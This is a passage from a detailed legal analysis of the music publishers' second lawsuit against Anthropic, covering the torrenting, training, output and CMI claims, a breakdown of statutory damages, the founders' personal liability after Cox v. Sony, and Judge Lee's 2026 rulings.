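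Chat GPT Is Eating the World said there was "no question" that the publishers wanted the suit to become "Bartz II". Anthropic had used the same label against them in the October 2025 confidentiality dispute. If the aim was a settlement on the scale of *Bartz*, the piracy claim alone was a modest start. The *Bartz* authors had a certified class and a settlement covering 482,460 works, while the publishers have no class and listed 714 songs.

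Any pressure from the claim would therefore have to come from elsewhere. The list could grow, the publishers could question more of Anthropic's leaders about what they knew, and two founders might have to pay damages themselves. Music Business Worldwide's *6 key arguments from Concord and UMG's $3bn Anthropic lawsuit* called the decision to name the founders a "significant escalation" in the music industry's litigation against AI companies.

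The publishers needed a separate suit because the court had refused their amendment. Bloomberg Law's *Music Publishers File Fresh Anthropic AI Suit With Piracy Claim* (2026) describes a claim "they couldn't add to the original case". The refusal does not explain why they also included 20,517 other songs in the new suit.

### Why they also sued over training and output

Anthropic itself wrote in its March 2026 reply brief that the publishers "could have brought a standalone torrenting claim, but they did not".

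In the complaint, Concord Music Group and the other publishers say that the additional claims concern new conduct. Anthropic had released more models since the publishers revised their complaint in the first suit, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 between September and November 2025. The publishers allege that Anthropic trains each model from scratch on newly copied text, and that each one therefore infringes their songs again. They also say that Anthropic's output guardrails cover only a limited set of songs, including those in the first suit, and leave the rest of their catalogues unprotected.

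The remedies suggest a further reason. The known downloads date from 2021 and 2022. If the publishers won on those alone, they could collect damages and have the files destroyed, but Anthropic could go on training Claude on lyrics from websites without a licence. The publishers say they are "eager" to develop the market for AI licences. To get Anthropic to buy one, they need a ruling on training, or at least a serious risk of one. They also ask the court to order Anthropic to identify the lyrics it has used.

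Saving the newer models for a third suit would also have carried a procedural risk, because Anthropic could have accused the publishers of splitting their claims again.

### How the piracy and training claims support each other

Each of the five counts incorporates the first 139 paragraphs of the complaint. The torrenting allegations are therefore formally part of the training claim, even though the torrenting and training claims concern different lists of songs. The publishers use these allegations in the training claim in several ways.

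The publishers broaden the idea of the central library. The library in *Bartz* held pirated and scanned books, but the one they describe also holds text from the internet, including their lyrics. They could then argue that Anthropic collected those lyrics for general use and that training was only one of its purposes. But Judge Alsup's ruling on the library depended on how Anthropic got its copies. He found that the scanned copies were fair use because Anthropic had bought the printed books, and that the pirated copies were not because it had no right to any copy. Lyrics from a licensed website fall into neither group, so his ruling gives little guidance on them.

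The publishers' claim about the Books3 collection connects piracy to commercial training more directly. They allege that Books3 contains many books with their songs and that Anthropic still trains its newest models on The Pile, a larger dataset that includes it. If they proved this, they would show that Anthropic used pirated songbooks to train commercial models, which its denial about LibGen and PiLiMi does not cover. However, to show that Anthropic used The Pile, they cite a paper it published in 2021, and they give no source for the claim that it still does.

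The publishers also use the piracy to argue about Anthropic's character as a user. They write that the company pays for power, hardware, software and labour but refuses to pay for the works it trains on. They want a judge weighing the purpose of the training to see it as part of a habit that began with LibGen. It is uncertain how much this argument could count. Judge Chhabria doubted that bad faith has any place in fair use, while the Copyright Office would count the knowing use of pirated data against the defence but not treat it as decisive. Under either view, a court could not reject fair use for lyrics from the web simply because Anthropic pirated other files.

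The count about copyright management information (CMI) involves the same people and the same period. In June 2021, the month of the LibGen download, Mann and Kaplan allegedly agreed that one text-extraction tool left too much "useless junk" in web pages. The publishers say that the junk included copyright notices, and they describe an example in which a rival tool removed one. They can therefore argue that a founder took pirated books and discarded ownership information within weeks. But the messages may be innocent, because web pages are full of menus and footers that are useless for training, and engineers could want to remove them without thinking about copyright.

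The training claim can help the piracy claim in return if Judge Lee prefers Judge Chhabria's approach, under which downloading a work for training can be defended only if the training itself can. The publishers have pleaded market dilution, the theory Judge Chhabria found most promising, alleging that lyrics generated by Claude "compete with and dilute the market" for their songs.

The two claims are in tension over whether Anthropic used the torrented songbooks for training. Under Judge Alsup's reasoning, the publishers are better off if it did not, because an unused book is the hardest to defend. Showing that it did would help them tie the piracy to Claude, but would also give Anthropic the purpose it needs for its defense under Judge Chhabria's reasoning.

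For now the publishers avoid the choice by alleging that the torrenting was unlawful regardless of what Anthropic did with the books afterwards. Plaintiffs may plead in the alternative at this stage. The choice will be harder to avoid at summary judgment, when Anthropic's records should show what it used.

The publishers also use *Bartz* selectively. They cite Judge Alsup's fair use ruling for facts about Anthropic's book-scanning programme, which they include in their training claim, but do not mention that he found the scanning to be fair use. They argue that the programme differs from Google's because Anthropic gives the public no searchable database. This does not address Judge Alsup's reasoning, which did not rely on any such public benefit.

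### Anthropic's response

Anthropic had made no public comment when Music Business Worldwide reported the filing. Its early responses in court concerned whether the two suits should be handled together. In February 2026 it argued that Judge Lee should treat them as related and hear both, while the publishers took no definite position, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2026) reported. The blog observed that the outcome would be much the same as if she had allowed the amendment.

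On 10 March, Anthropic (2026) asked the judge to pause the second suit until the first was over. It mainly argued that the publishers had reasserted "the same infringement theories already being litigated" over 499 songs and applied them to 20,517 more. It called the torrenting allegations "a small fraction of the new case" and objected that it would have to investigate who owned more than 20,000 songs before knowing whether the underlying claims were sound. It also questioned the publishers' urgency, since they had waited months to sue after failing to get the amendment and had not asked for a preliminary injunction.

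The publishers called the comparison of numbers "disingenuous". They said the list of torrented songs was short because Anthropic had concealed what it took. They also said Anthropic could hardly treat the piracy claim as minor after telling the court that the claim would transform the first suit.

Anthropic's description is fair for most of the complaint. The legal theories about training, output and CMI largely repeat the first suit, although they concern other songs and newer models. Judge Lee of the US District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in her April 2026 order that the vicarious infringement claim appeared to rest on "nearly verbatim allegations" from the earlier case, and told the parties to discuss withdrawing it.

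The description does not fit the torrenting claim. Anthropic acknowledged in its March motion that the claim involved a new way of acquiring works and a new theory based on the right to distribute them. It also wrote that if it won the first suit, the training and CMI claims in the second would fall away or shrink, "leaving only Publishers' acquisition-related claim". Both sides agree that a fair use victory in the first suit would not remove the piracy claim.

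Anthropic did not defend the downloads themselves in either of its briefs on the pause. It referred to "alleged" torrenting and neither admitted nor denied that the publishers' songbooks were among the files.

Anthropic has also complained publicly about repeated claims. When Sony and Warner sued later in 2026 through one of the same law firms, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the lawyers were "recycling allegations from cases already before the courts".

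## How much of the $3 billion depends on piracy

The publishers put the potential damages at more than $3 billion when they announced the second suit. The songs they list as torrented account for at most $107.1 million of that, or about 3.5 per cent. The rest depends on the claims about training and Claude's output. Because a court makes only one award per song in a case, the piracy claim adds almost nothing if the publishers win on training and matters most financially if they lose on it.

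### How the law prices an infringement

A copyright owner who wins can choose either actual or statutory damages at any time before final judgment. Actual damages cover the owner's losses and the defendant's profits from the infringement, neither of which the owner has to prove to get statutory damages. The publishers ask for statutory damages and reserve the right to choose actual damages instead, but that would be a poor choice for the torrenting. The obvious loss from one pirated songbook is a share of its price, and Anthropic would argue that hardly any of its revenue came from songbooks.

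The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *17.37 Copyright—Damages—Statutory Damages*, gives an ordinary range of $750 to $30,000 for each work. The maximum rises to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, and the minimum falls to $200 if it was innocent. Wilfulness doesn't raise the minimum, so a jury that found Anthropic had acted wilfully could still award $750 a song. Jurors have wide discretion within the range and may consider the owner's lost revenue, the infringer's profits and the need to punish or deter.

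The registration deadlines that limited the *Bartz* class apply here too. The publishers say all their listed songs are registered, but Anthropic can still check the dates.

The rule that matters most here is in the U.S. Code's *17 U.S.C. § 504. Remedies for infringement*, which provides for one award for "all infringements involved in the action, with respect to any one work". According to the official notes to the section, published by GovInfo, a court multiplies the range by the number of works and not by the number of owners or exclusive rights. Several things follow for the torrenting claim:

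- If Anthropic both downloaded and uploaded "Wild Horses", the publishers get one award for the song.
- If two publishers each own part of a song, they share one award.
- If other BitTorrent users received a song thousands of times from Anthropic, as the publishers estimate, the number of awards stays the same. A jury could still take the sharing into account when it chose the amount.
- If Amodei and Mann are jointly liable with Anthropic, the publishers can seek the money from any of the three but cannot collect it three times.

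Violations involving copyright management information (CMI) have a separate range of $2,500 to $25,000. It applies to each violation, not to each work.

### The two lists in dollars

The table applies four possible rates to the torrenting list and to the list for training and output.

| Amount per song | 714 torrented songs | 20,517 songs in training and output |
|---|---|---|
| $750 (ordinary minimum) | $535,500 | $15.4 million |
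| $3,000 (approximate *Bartz* settlement rate) | $2.1 million | $61.6 million |
| $30,000 (ordinary maximum) | $21.4 million | $615.5 million |
| $150,000 (wilful maximum) | $107.1 million | $3.078 billion |

The $3 billion headline figure is in the bottom right corner. To reach it, the publishers would have to show that Anthropic wilfully infringed all 20,517 songs, and a jury would have to award the maximum for each one. Without a finding of wilfulness, the maximum total is about $616 million.

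The *Bartz* rate is only a rough guide, because it also covered claims about training and Anthropic paid it per book. A songbook with fifty songs would have counted as one book. Still, settling the torrenting claim at that rate for the works now listed would cost Anthropic about $2 million, a small sum compared with the $1.5 billion it has already agreed to pay.

At the same rate per song, the training and output list is worth about 29 times as much as the torrenting list. A jury might use different rates, because the evidence of wilfulness is more direct for the torrenting, while Anthropic can say that it reasonably believed training was lawful. If both claims succeeded, the torrenting claim could still be worth more, but only if the jury awarded far more per song for it. At $150,000 for each torrented song and $750 for each song used in training, it would be worth about seven times as much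 as the training claim. If the torrenting award stayed at $150,000, the two claims would be worth the same at an average training award of about $5,200.

### The report that 20,000 songs were torrented

PPC Land, a marketing news site, confused the two lists, as IPWatchdog did, and wrote that the publishers accuse Anthropic of downloading more than 20,000 compositions using BitTorrent. The publishers say the torrented books contained "hundreds or thousands" of their works, but they list only 714. Music Business Worldwide kept the two lists separate.

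The mistake makes the piracy claim look worth $3 billion on its own. If a court ruled that training is fair use, the publishers could recover almost none of that money on the present lists unless they proved infringing output, but the mistake makes it seem that they could still recover most of it.

### Which songs appear on both lists

The two lists contain 21,231 entries in total, but Concord Music Group and the other publishers told the court in February 2026 that the second suit covers 20,662 different songs, so 569 songs are on both lists. The other 145 torrented songs are not on the training and output list.

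The publishers also said that 145 of the torrented songs are in the first suit. None of the 20,517 songs on the training and output list is in the first suit, so those 145 must be missing from that list. Exactly 145 torrented songs are missing from it, so these must be the same songs, assuming the publishers counted correctly.

The pattern suggests that the publishers left these songs off the second training list on purpose, since they were already suing over them in the first suit. Every torrented song is the subject of a training claim in one of the two suits, 569 in the second and 145 in the first.

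### What each outcome could cost

The next table gives the most Anthropic could owe in the second suit under each combination of rulings, assuming it wilfully infringed every song. The amounts exclude the output and CMI claims.

| | Torrenting infringes | Torrenting does not infringe |
|---|---|---|
| **Training infringes** | $3.099 billion (20,662 songs) | $3.078 billion (20,517 songs) |
| **Training is fair use** | $107.1 million (714 songs) | Nothing |

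If the publishers win on training, also winning on torrenting would add damages only for the 145 songs missing from the training list, worth at most $21.75 million. For the other 569 songs in the torrenting claim, torrenting is a second ground for the same award, although it could persuade a jury to set that award higher.

If the publishers lose on training, the torrenting claim is still worth up to $107.1 million, a small part of what they could lose. Without that claim, they would have nothing in this table. The amount is less certain under Judge Chhabria's approach in *Kadrey*, where a finding that training was fair use could also excuse the downloads. The publishers would then need to win on the uploading.

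### Two awards for the same song

The 145 songs in both suits raise a question of double recovery. The publishers could win an award in the first suit for Anthropic's use of a song in training, then ask for another in the second suit because Anthropic torrented the same song. If they had brought both claims in a single case, they would have received one award for that song.

The statute's wording helps the publishers. It limits them to one award for the infringements "involved in the action", and the torrenting was not involved in the first action. They can add that they tried to include it and Anthropic objected. Anthropic could answer that the limit would mean little if an owner could avoid it by filing twice, and that the publishers should not gain from having asked too late to include the torrenting. A jury could also consider the first award when deciding how much more was needed to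 punish or deter.

The text seems to favour the publishers, but little money depends on the question. The second awards could total at most $21.75 million, about a fifth of the torrenting claim and well under one per cent of the $3 billion. The question also would not arise if Anthropic won the first suit, because there would be no earlier award for these songs.

If the publishers won everything in both suits and the court refused a second award for the same song, the torrenting claim would add no awards, because all 714 songs would already be covered by an award for training.

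### Whether a songbook counts as one work

The $107.1 million figure assumes that each song earns its own award. But under the Copyright Act, all the parts of a compilation count as one work when a court calculates statutory damages, and a songbook is a compilation in the everyday sense. If Anthropic downloaded a book with a hundred listed songs, it could owe at most $15 million for that book if the songs counted separately, or $150,000 if they counted as one work.

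In *VHT v. Zillow* (2023), a case about photographs of homes, the Ninth Circuit asked whether the parts of a compilation had "lived their own copyright lives". The court treated the photographs as separate works because the owner marketed and licensed them individually, Zillow had used each one independently, and each had its own economic value. In an earlier case, the court had counted each episode of a television series separately.

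Most of this favours the publishers. Songwriters write songs one at a time, publishers license them one at a time for films and recordings, and "Eye of the Tiger" has value outside any songbook. The publishers are also suing as owners of the songs, not of the books. Anthropic's best point is that it torrented whole books, in collections of millions, rather than individual songs. It probably did not know which songs the books contained. But it also did not choose the books for how they arranged the songs, so this point does not clearly make the songbook the relevant work.

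If Anthropic won this argument, the number of works in the torrenting claim would fall to the number of books involved. The argument applies less to the training claim, because the publishers trace most of the lyrics in that claim to websites, where each song normally has its own page.

### What the output claim could add

The output claim covers the same 20,517 songs as the training claim, and the publishers plead both in Count II. If training infringes, the output claim adds no further awards. If training is fair use, the output claim is the only one that could in theory support the whole $3.078 billion.

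In practice, the publishers would need proof for each song. According to PayAuthors' *Dario Amodei asks the court to dismiss the music publishers' direct torrenting* (2026), Anthropic argued in August that the complaint contains no example of Claude reproducing any of the 20,517 songs. Proving that Claude's answers infringed a hundred songs would make Anthropic liable for at most $15 million. To match the torrenting claim, the publishers would have to prove infringement for 714 songs.

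Judge Lee later dismissed claims against Anthropic and Amodei with leave to amend, but the $3 billion maximum in the table probably still stands. Anthropic had asked her to dismiss only the output and CMI claims. Law360 described the dismissed claims as covering lyrics from more than 20,000 songs, and the training claim covers those same songs.

The publishers later dropped their vicarious claim, but this did not lower the maximum because their claims over training and output could already produce an award for every song.

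### What the CMI claim could add

Damages for the CMI claim come from another section of the Copyright Act, and the publishers ask for them on top of the awards for infringement. If Anthropic committed one violation for each of the 20,517 songs, it would owe between $51.3 million and $512.9 million on this claim. At the top of every range, the second suit would then be worth about $3.61 billion before legal fees and interest.

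At its maximum, the CMI claim is worth almost five times as much as the torrenting claim. At the minimum rates, it would also be worth more than the training claim, because a CMI violation costs at least $2,500, while the minimum for an ordinary infringement is $750. The total could be higher if a court counted a new violation each time Anthropic prepared the same lyrics for another model.

The claim is hard to win because the publishers have to prove that Anthropic removed the information intentionally and knew, or had reason to know, that this would help or conceal an infringement. If training is fair use, they will need to identify some other infringement, such as lyrics in Claude's answers.

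In September 2026, the Ninth Circuit added to the difficulty by upholding the dismissal of similar claims about an AI coding model in *Doe v. GitHub*. The next day, Anthropic told Judge Lee that the decision supported its argument against the CMI claim in the first suit, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026). Judge Lee has to follow the Ninth Circuit, so the decision could affect the second suit too.

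### Whether the torrenting list has grown

The publishers expected the torrenting list to grow, but it apparently has not. Concord Music Group's *First Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), filed on 6 April, has the same totals of 714 and 20,517. The publishers did use the shorter list for a second count, replacing the contributory claim over Claude's users with one against Amodei and Mann for the torrenting. Since the new claim concerns the same 714 songs and downloads, the maximum remained $107.1 million.

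The publishers then filed a second amended complaint. AI Musicpreneur, a site about AI and the music business, reported that the new complaint was identical to the previous one except that it dropped the vicarious claim. Reports that the case now covers roughly 21,000 works are consistent with this, because 20,662 rounds to 21,000.

The publishers could still add songs to the torrenting claim, and each one could raise that claim's maximum by $150,000. With 10,000 songs, the maximum would reach $1.5 billion, the amount of the *Bartz* settlement. Songs already on the training list would add to the total only if the training claim failed, while new songs would add to it either way.

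## March to November 2026: who answers for the torrenting

The publishers' April 2026 amendment changed the case against Dario Amodei and Benjamin Mann, the two Anthropic founders who might have to pay damages over the torrented songs, without raising the sum at stake. Twelve days earlier, the Supreme Court had made it much harder to hold a company liable for its customers' copyright infringement. The publishers then dropped their contributory claim over Claude's users and brought a new contributory claim against Amodei and Mann over the downloads.

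In November, Judge Lee dismissed some of the publishers' claims, most likely including the claim that Amodei copied the songs himself. Nobody had asked her to dismiss the torrenting claim against Anthropic.

### The Supreme Court's decision in *Cox v. Sony*

Cox Communications sells internet access to millions of subscribers. A monitoring company told it of more than 160,000 instances of suspected infringement on their accounts, including illegal music sharing. Cox issued warnings and suspended some customers. Several music companies thought this inadequate and sued, according to *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, a case summary from the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center. A jury awarded them $1 billion in 2019. In 2024 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the finding of contributory infringement but rejected the vicarious infringement claim and ordered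 a new trial on damages.

On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed that finding too. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven justices, while Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed only with the result. *Knowledge Isn't Enough* (Crouch, 2026) points out that the Copyright Act, unlike patent law, has no specific provision on contributory infringement.

The majority held that a service provider is contributorily liable "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement", in the words quoted by Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. A copyright owner can prove that intent in two ways:

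- by showing that the provider actively induced the infringement, for example by promoting its service as a way to get free music;
- by showing that the provider sold a service tailored to infringement.

Continuing to serve customers after learning that they infringe is not enough for secondary liability. Justice Sotomayor would have allowed such liability in more cases. She argued for keeping the older test of whether the defendant materially contributed to the infringement, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026), a notice from an association of intellectual property lawyers. The association had taken the same position in its own brief.

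The publishers' original contributory claim relied heavily on that older test. They said Anthropic gave people access to Claude, knew they were using it to get lyrics, and could have taken "simple steps" to avoid contributing. Their argument followed Ninth Circuit decisions such as *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007), which held that the operator of a computer system could be liable if it knew of specific infringing material and failed to take simple measures against it.

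After *Cox*, the publishers would have had to prove that Anthropic intended people to use Claude for infringement. They had alleged something close to this, that Anthropic trained its models on lyrics to enable infringing answers. But Claude has many lawful uses, and Anthropic's guardrails against reproducing lyrics are hard to reconcile with promoting Claude for infringement.

### From Claude's users to the founders

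Concord Music Group and the other publishers allege in Count III, the new contributory infringement count, that Amodei "expressly directed, controlled, and intentionally induced" the downloads, and that they would not have happened without his approval.

*After Supreme Court's decision in Cox Communications, Concord Music changes its claim*, a post on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, describes the switch from Anthropic to the founders as "no doubt" a reaction to the ruling. This is the blog's inference, but the timing and the new emphasis on inducement support it.

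The publishers did not need to name Anthropic in the new count. An employer is normally liable for what its employees do as part of their jobs, so if Mann and his colleagues infringed copyright by downloading books for the company, Anthropic is liable under Count I. The founders' position is more complicated because the publishers give them different roles in the two downloads.

| Download | Who allegedly ran it | Amodei's alleged role | Mann's alleged role |
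|---|---|---|---|
| LibGen, June 2021 | Mann | Directed and approved it | Downloaded the files |
| PiLiMi, July 2022 | Two other employees | Directed and approved it | Directed and approved it |

Mann is clearly open to a direct claim over LibGen. His position on PiLiMi is much like Amodei's, since the publishers now say that two other people downloaded it. Count III therefore gives the publishers a second way to pursue Amodei over both libraries and Mann over PiLiMi. Neither torrenting count divides the 714 songs between the two libraries.

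The direct infringers in the new count are Mann and other Anthropic employees. The publishers do not use the count to argue that the founders helped strangers in the BitTorrent swarm infringe, an omission that could matter if they prove uploading. Judge Chhabria let the *Kadrey* plaintiffs add that theory against Meta, but *Cox* probably makes it harder to prove, because someone who uploads pieces of a book only as a side effect of downloading it may not intend anyone else to infringe.

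### The documents unsealed in *Bartz*

The January complaint already cited Mann's deposition. For the amendment, the publishers added internal messages and other records that had since become public in *Bartz*:

- On 7 June 2021, Mann wrote on Slack that he was "[c]urrently pulling libgen". Anthropic confirmed in written answers that he had torrented the LibGen files himself.
- Amodei and Anthropic's head of pretraining discussed the company's use of LibGen and estimated the "cost to buy all the books in libgen".
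- An employee who torrented PiLiMi described its contents as coming from "a popular (and illegal) library".
- An Anthropic memo noted that books published after 1929 and found on the web are often pirated.

The publishers also allege that company policy required senior leaders, including Amodei and chief science officer Jared Kaplan, to approve any new dataset before staff obtained or used it.

This material makes a very strong case that Mann downloaded the files from LibGen. Anthropic would also have difficulty arguing that its staff misunderstood what the pirate libraries were.

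The case against Amodei is less complete. His discussion of what the books would cost suggests that he knew they were for sale, but the publishers don't say when it took place. If it came after the download, it would be weak evidence that he approved the download beforehand. The publishers still rely on Mann's testimony to show that Amodei approved LibGen. They cite nothing for their statement that he and other leaders discussed and authorised the PiLiMi download a year later. The approval policy could help support that statement if the publishers can produce it and show that people followed it.

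The publishers quote one unsealed memo to support their market dilution argument, though it has no direct bearing on the torrenting. In it, Amodei predicted that training AI models would become "an increasingly extractive concentrator of wealth" in more and more industries, with writing and music among his examples.

### Why the publishers dropped the vicarious claim

The April amendment kept the vicarious claim over infringement by Claude's users, but the publishers gave it up within weeks.

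The publishers started with the first suit, telling Anthropic on 19 April that they would not pursue the contributory and vicarious claims and asking it to agree to a dismissal. Anthropic had not agreed by the next day, when they filed Concord Music Group's *Publishers' Notice of Voluntary Dismissal of Counts II and III With Prejudice* (2026). They gave no reason, but the two sides had been discussing Anthropic's upcoming motion for summary judgment. Anthropic still filed that motion against both claims.

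Judge Lee pointed out that a notice was the wrong procedure, because a plaintiff can drop a whole lawsuit by notice but must amend the complaint to remove individual claims. She also told the parties to discuss withdrawing the nearly identical vicarious claim in the second suit.

The publishers later withdrew it, this time without prejudice, so they could try to revive it. Wieduwilt's *Music publishers drop vicarious claim against Anthropic after Cox ruling* attributes both withdrawals to the Supreme Court.

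*Cox* is a good explanation for the contributory claims but only a partial one for the vicarious claims. The Supreme Court's ruling concerned contributory liability. The Fourth Circuit had already rejected vicarious liability because Cox charged a flat fee and did not profit directly from its subscribers' infringement. The publishers had a better argument on that point against Anthropic, which charges business customers by how much text they submit and receive. They alleged that Anthropic earns money both when those customers' users request lyrics and when Claude supplies them.

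The publishers' greater difficulty was probably evidence. A vicarious claim requires proof that users infringed, and at summary judgment they could no longer rely on allegations. They had dropped the claim in the first suit just before summary judgment, so they had little reason to defend a nearly identical one in the second, especially after the judge suggested they withdraw it.

### A short pause instead of an indefinite one

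On 24 April, Judge Lee paused the second suit for about 90 days but refused to put it on hold indefinitely. She also paused the first suit and a case that BMG, another music publisher, had filed in March over 493 songs. The pause was meant to let the parties coordinate the three cases and deal with the abandoned claims.

In her order, Judge Lee of the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused the stay partly because the second suit raised new claims and theories. She also thought a long stay was more likely to delay the overall resolution of the cases than to speed it up.

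She did not list the new theories, but torrenting was probably one of them, since she had named the suit the "BitTorrent Case" and regarded its vicarious claim as a repetition.

Judge Lee took Anthropic's objection to the number of songs more seriously. She asked the parties to consider litigating a set of "prioritized or representative works" first. She compared this to a bellwether plan, in which a court tries a few cases from a large group so both sides can see what the rest may be worth.

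Sampling would suit the training claim, because Anthropic probably used the lyrics of most of the 20,517 songs in a similar way. The torrenting claim would need its own sample, because only about 3.5 per cent of the songs in the second suit are on the torrenting list. A random selection of 100 songs would contain three or four of them.

Ownership disputes could complicate any selection. A song with several writers often has several publishers, and some of BMG's songs also appear in the Concord cases. Anthropic suggested that the different plaintiffs might dispute who owned what. Judge Lee ordered all three sets of parties to report on how likely these disputes were and whether she could decide the pending summary judgment motions before resolving the disputes.

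### Anthropic's August motion

When the pause ended on 3 August, Anthropic asked Judge Lee to dismiss the output claim and the claim about copyright management information (CMI), but not the torrenting or training claims. The torrenting claim would have been difficult to challenge at this stage because Judge Lee had refused in June to dismiss the film companies' torrenting case against Meta, and because fair use usually depends on evidence that a judge does not consider on a motion to dismiss.

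Anthropic argued that the publishers had filed several complaints without giving "even a single example" of Claude reproducing one of the listed songs in its output. Music Business Worldwide reported that Anthropic asked for a dismissal with prejudice, arguing that the publishers had had years to find one. The publishers had alleged in general terms that the models still produced infringing lyrics, that users could easily get around the guardrails, and that discovery would reveal countless examples.

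Anthropic has the stronger argument here. It holds the records of users' conversations, so the publishers cannot be expected to know what most people have asked Claude. But they can use Claude themselves, and if the guardrails leave most of their catalogue unprotected, as they say, an example should not be hard to find. They may have hesitated because Anthropic could object that they had authorised any copy Claude gave to their own investigator. Even so, an example would have made it more plausible that Claude gives the same answer to other people.

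The publishers replied on 31 August. Law360's *Music Publishers Fight To Keep $3B Anthropic IP Case Alive* reported that they called Anthropic's arguments "thin challenges" that misstated the law and ignored the publishers' "extensive" allegations.

### The CMI claim and *Doe v. GitHub*

Anthropic's main argument against the CMI claim was that the law only forbids removing copyright information from a complete work. The complete works in this case are musical compositions, and Anthropic said the publishers had never alleged that it possessed those.

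This fits lyrics taken from websites, which usually come without the music, but not the torrenting allegations, because a songbook contains both words and music. For the songs on both the torrenting list and the longer one, the publishers allege that Anthropic had the full composition. But they also say that those songbooks arrived with the authors' and owners' names intact, and they don't describe Anthropic removing them. The publishers therefore have the least evidence of removal for the songs where they can most easily show a complete work.

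The Ninth Circuit decided *Doe v. GitHub* in September, after Anthropic had filed its motion. Programmers had accused GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI of building a coding assistant, Copilot, that reproduced their code without the required credits and licence terms. The trial judge dismissed the programmers' CMI claims because they had not shown that Copilot produced identical copies of their work, and the Ninth Circuit affirmed, as PayAuthors reported.

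The decision helps Anthropic most against the allegation that Claude omits songwriters' names when it supplies lyrics. It less clearly answers the allegation that Anthropic, in preparing training data, chose software that deleted copyright notices from existing web pages, because that would be removal in the literal sense. Judge Lee had allowed this version of the claim to proceed in the first suit in October 2025, before the Ninth Circuit ruled.

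If training is fair use, the publishers also need to show that removing copyright management information (CMI) concealed some other infringement. Judge Chhabria rejected the CMI claim in *Kadrey* for lack of one. The torrenting could be that infringement, but the publishers would then need to explain how deleting notices from web pages helped hide the downloading of songbooks.

### Whether approving a download counts as copying

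Amodei filed his own motion the same day as Anthropic. He asked Judge Lee to dismiss the direct infringement claim against him, but not the contributory claim. His lawyers argued that the publishers alleged "zero facts of any unlawful copying by Dr. Amodei himself", and that everything they did allege about him described contributory infringement. Neither motion challenged the claims against Mann.

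According to PayAuthors, the publishers answered that a chief executive is directly liable when he authorises or directs the copying. They had alleged that Amodei told employees to torrent from both libraries.

Both sides can cite existing decisions. In the Ninth Circuit, a direct infringer must be the immediate cause of the copying. In *Fox Broadcasting v. Dish Network* (2014), the court held that viewers who told a video recorder to save a programme made the copy, even though Dish supplied and ran the system. By the same reasoning, Mann made the LibGen copies because he ran the download.

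Amodei has a further argument in *Subafilms v. MGM-Pathe* (1994). The Copyright Act gives an owner the exclusive right "to do and to authorize" acts such as copying. The Ninth Circuit held that Congress added the words "to authorize" to confirm that contributory infringers could be liable. If authorising someone else's copying is contributory rather than direct infringement, the publishers named Amodei in the wrong count.

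The publishers can rely on the general rule that company officers are personally liable for wrongs they authorise or direct, even when they act for the company. The Ninth Circuit stated this rule in *Committee for Idaho's High Desert v. Yost* (1996), a dispute over an organisation's name. In *VHT v. Zillow* (2019), it also indicated that a defendant could be a direct infringer if it selected the material or instigated the copying. An executive who picks a pirate library and orders an employee to download it arguably does both.

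*Yost* shows that Amodei cannot escape liability merely because he was acting for Anthropic. It does not settle whether his liability is direct or contributory, which *Subafilms* addresses more directly. Amodei's argument therefore seems somewhat stronger if he only approved the download. The publishers' argument would be stronger if they could show that he chose the files or closely supervised the download.

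The maximum award for each song is the same under either count, but only the contributory claim requires the publishers to prove that Amodei intended the infringement and did something to bring it about.

An order to torrent LibGen would easily meet that standard. The claim would be much weaker if Mann proposed the download and Amodei didn't object. The alleged approval policy could matter then, because consent looks more like inducement if nobody could go ahead without it. The publishers might also have to prove that Amodei knew torrenting would send the books to other people, since he could have intended the downloading without thinking about the uploading.

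### The dismissal on 4 November

Judge Lee was due to hear both motions on 4 November. Law360 reported that she ruled that day, dismissing claims against Anthropic and Amodei over lyrics from more than 20,000 songs but giving the publishers leave to amend.

Law360's summary does not identify the counts. The best guide to them is what the defendants requested, because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss rarely grants more than that.

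| Claim | Defendant | Did anyone seek dismissal? | Probable status after 4 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct infringement by torrenting | Anthropic | No | Continues |
| Direct infringement by torrenting | Mann | No | Continues |
| Direct infringement by torrenting | Amodei | Yes | Dismissed, with leave to amend |
| Contributory infringement by torrenting | Amodei and Mann | No | Continues |
| Training | Anthropic | No | Continues |
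| Output | Anthropic | Yes | Dismissed in whole or part, with leave to amend |
| CMI | Anthropic | Yes | Dismissed in whole or part, with leave to amend |

The result for Amodei is the easiest to infer because he had challenged only one claim. Anthropic had challenged two, and "claims" could mean that it defeated both or only one. The figure of 20,000 songs fits Anthropic's motion but not Amodei's, because the publishers have sued him only over the 714 torrented songs.

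If Judge Lee granted only what the defendants requested, Anthropic still faces the torrenting and training claims, and Amodei still faces the contributory claim over the same downloads. The headline *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* could easily give readers the impression that the whole case had collapsed.

Leave to amend also means that Anthropic did not get the permanent dismissal it wanted for the output claim. The publishers could repair that claim by finding answers in which Claude reproduces songs on their list. To restore the direct claim against Amodei, they would need facts about what he did himself, such as choosing the files or supervising the download. The CMI claim may be the hardest to save, because better facts would not help if the problem is how the Ninth Circuit reads the statute.

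Similar arguments are already before Judge Lee in BMG's case. On 13 October, Anthropic asked her to dismiss BMG's CMI claim and its claim over lyrics produced by newer Claude models, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to dismiss BMG's lyrics-output claim* (2026). The hearing is set for 24 February 2027.

Judge Lee's April schedule for the second suit covered only the motions to dismiss and set no trial date. If the publishers file another complaint, the defendants can challenge it again or answer it. In an answer, Anthropic would have to respond to each allegation, including the one that its pirated files contained the publishers' songbooks.

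## Autumn 2026: the fair use hearings and the suits that copied the claim

While the second suit was in early motions, the first suit reached the question of whether training Claude on lyrics is fair use. The answer will decide how much the piracy claim matters. Judge Lee heard argument on 21 and 30 October 2026 and had not ruled by early December. By then, three more groups of music publishers had sued Anthropic, and all three had included the pirated songbooks in their claims.

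### What each side asked for

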